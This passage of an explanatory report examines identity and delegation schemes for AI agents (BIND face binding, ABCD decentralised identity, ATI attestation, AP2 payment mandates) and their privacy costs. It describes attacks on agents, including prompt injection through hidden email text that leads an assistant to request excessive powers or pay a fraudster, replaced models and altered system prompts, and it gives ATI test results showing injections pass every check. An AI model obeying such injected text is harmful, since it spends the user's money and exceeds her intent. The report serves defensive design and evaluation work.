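A secure chip can stop an intruder who controls the agent's machine from copying the key, but the intruder may still be able to use the chip to sign requests.

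### Binding a person's face to an agent

A token that names Dana doesn't prove that she, rather than someone else using her account, approved the agent. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes requiring a fresh scan of the user's face for each delegation. Its framework, BIND, is meant to counter attackers who alter a token in transit, invent a false user or agent, or use a genuine token for a different agent or task.

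BIND converts the permission and the face into strings of bits, then combines them so that only a similar face can recover the permission:

1. The assistant works out what powers it needs. Dana's device encrypts these together with the assistant's ID, and adds redundant bits that make it possible to correct errors later.
2. The device scans Dana's face and converts the scan into a string of the same length.
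3. It compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result goes into the delegation token, which the assistant keeps.
4. Before acting, the assistant presents the token to an identity provider that has an earlier scan of Dana's face. The provider repeats the comparison, using the token and the earlier scan. This recovers the encrypted permission, with an error wherever the two scans differ.
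5. If the scans differ in no more than about 14% of their bits, the provider can correct the errors. A separate token service then decrypts the permission and issues the assistant's login credentials.

For example, a permission of 101100 and a face of 011010 produce the token 110110. If the earlier scan is 011011, which differs from the face by one bit, the provider gets 101101, one bit away from the permission. A stranger's face would leave too many errors to correct.

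In its main result, BIND accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones on one set of face photographs. With the same settings and face-recognition model, it accepted 93% of genuine matches and 0.12% of false ones on a second set, and 89% and none on a third. At a 96% acceptance rate, one genuine approval in 25 fails and the user has to try again. The error rates for the first set are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 comparisons between different people. With no false matches in 500 comparisons, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

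An attacker who obtained Dana's stored scan could approve any agent in her name, because everything else needed to make a BIND token is public, and she can't change her face. By default, the identity provider stores the scan unprotected, although Benjamin and colleagues say other techniques could protect it. They leave a rigorous security analysis to future work. The tests compared existing photographs, so they do not show whether a deepfake would pass.

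A more basic weakness is that the assistant proposes its own powers. If hidden text in an email leads it to ask for too much and Dana approves without reading carefully, her face scan will authorize the excessive request. Each new helper agent also needs another scan. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring scans only for critical tasks, which would reduce interruptions.

### Decentralised identity and a named owner

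BIND relies on an identity provider that everyone trusts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* deals with agents that trade with strangers and share no such provider with them. Its ABCD framework combines four kinds of evidence: an algorithmic fingerprint of the agent's model, a behavioural record, a cryptographic identity and a delegation from a human owner.

The cryptographic identity is a decentralised identifier (DID), which the agent derives from its public key. A service checks the DID by sending the agent a new message to sign with the matching private key. The owner signs a record of ownership, which is stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

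The threat model adapts STRIDE to these agents. For instance, tampering includes secretly replacing an agent's model, repudiation means an owner denies responsibility for an agent, and elevation of privilege means an agent exceeds its budget or deadline.

In a worked example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait for 64 new blocks on the ledger, or about 13 minutes. On day 15, monitoring shows that the agent's response time has risen from 200 to 280 milliseconds, beyond the permitted change of 45. Alice fears that somebody has replaced the model and revokes the agent's permission five blocks after it submitted a $50,000 trade. The ledger takes about 20 blocks to make the revocation final, so the revocation takes effect about 25 blocks after the trade was submitted. The trade is still waiting at that point, so it fails.

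By the same figures, Alice has to revoke the permission by block 44, a little under nine minutes into the wait, or the trade may go through first.

The framework has mathematical proofs but no measurements. Its proof that monitoring will detect a replaced model assumes that the new model changes some monitored behaviour by more than the permitted amount. A replacement that was only 30 milliseconds slower would escape this check, and a busy network could cause a false alarm.

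The ownership record is more useful because it does not depend on statistics. It can show which owner is responsible for a bad trade. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that identifying the owner does not get the money back, beyond any funds the owner set aside in advance. If the owner used a pseudonym, the victim would first have to find out who the owner is.

### Attesting the model and its instructions

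*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) addresses replaced models more directly. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they don't need a higher authority. The certificates name the agent, its organisation and its role, but not a user, so the bank would still need a delegation token to know that the assistant was acting for Dana.

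ATI's threat model includes stolen certificates, replaced models, altered tools and malicious insiders. ATI checks the agent's certificate, then compares its model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. It also applies rules to each tool call, such as letting one organisation's agent read another's records but not change them. A signed log records what the agents do.

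Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities and tried 14 kinds of attack. They tested each attack with five wordings on five language models, all of which are small or old by now, and ran each combination three times. For half of the attacks, the table shows the share of attempts that failed.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials requests a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
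| Somebody secretly replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody resubmits a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Stored notes contain a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Without the three attacks for which Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results from how the checks work, it rose from 40% to 80%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks, and ATI would have scored lower if more of the 14 had been prompt injections. The results for individual attacks are more informative. They show that fixed checks work almost perfectly when an attack changes something they examine, and hardly at all otherwise.

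ATI did not make ordinary work harder: the agents completed 91% of normal tasks without it and 92% with it. Its checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, which is tiny compared with the seconds a language model may need. But the simulation ran in one process and did not use signed attestation reports. The software Nguyen and Husain released does use them, so its checks will probably take longer.

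This work appears to contradict OWASP, which said in its December 2025 guide that cryptographic attestation for language models did not yet exist. Under the released version of ATI, the company that runs an agent can send the bank a signed report of the agent's current model, tools and prompt. The bank compares the report with the approved versions listed in the agent's identity token. This is a form of attestation, and it would expose an employee who quietly changed the assistant's instructions.

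But it does not provide the proof that OWASP found missing. The machine that runs the agent produces the report, and an attacker who controls that machine can sign a false one. If the model runs on another company's servers, the machine can report which model it requested but cannot inspect the one that responded. Nguyen and Husain suggest, but have not built, attestation by secure hardware. This could provide stronger evidence of what is running, but only on machines with that hardware.

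The tests also leave out the most useful case. In the simulation, ATI checked the first agent that a request reached, but not the model or prompt of a second agent that the first passed the work to. The simulation also did not test whether one organisation could verify a signed report from another.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, is closer to everyday use than these research proposals. It relies on signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, each with a receipt. According to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol blog, the Checkout Mandate includes the buyer's conditions, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, payment method and timing.

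Suppose Dana wants ten tickets to a trade fair for at most 80 euros each, and they sell out within minutes. She can approve the conditions in advance and let the assistant buy the tickets when sales open. Google calls such purchases "Human Not Present" payments and added them in version 0.2, released on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. If the assistant tries to buy eleven tickets or spend 900 euros, the mandates make the mismatch visible. The bank token in the earlier example could not reveal a change of supplier, because it limited the amount but did not specify what the payment was for.

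The two mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute, but not always in Dana's favour. If a misled assistant puts a fraudster's account number in a mandate and Dana signs it, the evidence will show that she approved the payment.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related standard for tamper-proof logs of what users authorised their agents to do. Two FIDO working groups are continuing to develop AP2, according to AP2's website. *AP2*, a guide by the software vendor Lumar, described adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots", which is too little use to show how well mandates settle real disputes.

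### A valid credential for an unwanted action

These credentials can show who authorised an agent and what it was allowed to do, but none of them can show that the person wants what the agent is doing now.

Even if Dana's company adopted all of them, an assistant misled by a prompt injection would still pass every check, including her face scan and the attested prompt. That would explain why ATI made almost no difference to prompt injection.

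In Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, Pablo Fourez of Mastercard says he wants a user's intent to be "explicit, verifiable and trusted". Signatures can make an instruction explicit and verifiable, but they are less reliable evidence of intent, because people sign things they have misread and give instructions that do not cover every situation.

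More specific credentials can reduce the problem. A token for Dana's invoice could name the invoice and the supplier's account, and the bank could refuse to pay any other account. A fixed program, not the assistant, would have to copy the account number from the company's records. This works for invoices because the right payee is known in advance. It would not work if Dana asked for "a reasonable hotel near the client", because the right hotel isn't known in advance and only she can judge whether the assistant chose well. For tasks like that, the company can limit the price or ask her to confirm the booking.

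### The privacy objection

A credential that identifies Dana more reliably also makes her easier to track. Flanagan's concern about websites comparing their records applies to every service that receives Dana's name. The three proposals also create their own records. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that certificates and logs may reveal which organisations work together and how they communicate. Under the ABCD framework, competitors might work out a trading agent's strategy from its published behaviour.

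One reply is that services should receive only the information they need. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little information as possible in a token, and note that the token may sometimes identify the user only by a pseudonym. In the ABCD framework, an agent can show an auditor who owns it without revealing its model or performance. It could also show that it meets a performance rule by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

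The objection still partly stands, because every such disclosure in the ABCD framework includes the agent's DID. Two services can match their records by that identifier even if they learn nothing else about the agent. Using a different identifier for each service would make this matching harder, but it would also make it harder to recognise an agent that had caused trouble elsewhere.

Another reply is to divide the information between organisations. In BIND, the identity provider's log shows that Dana approved something, but the details are encrypted. The token service's log shows the agent and its powers, but not Dana's name. An investigator has to combine both logs to link her to the action. This protects her from a curious employee at either organisation, but not if the organisations cooperate or a court orders both to hand over their records.

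The strength of the objection depends on the service. Dana's bank already knows her and has to record her payments, so naming her in the assistant's token reveals little new. A supplier's public website doesn't need her identity, so a signed web request that names only the assistant's operator is usually enough.
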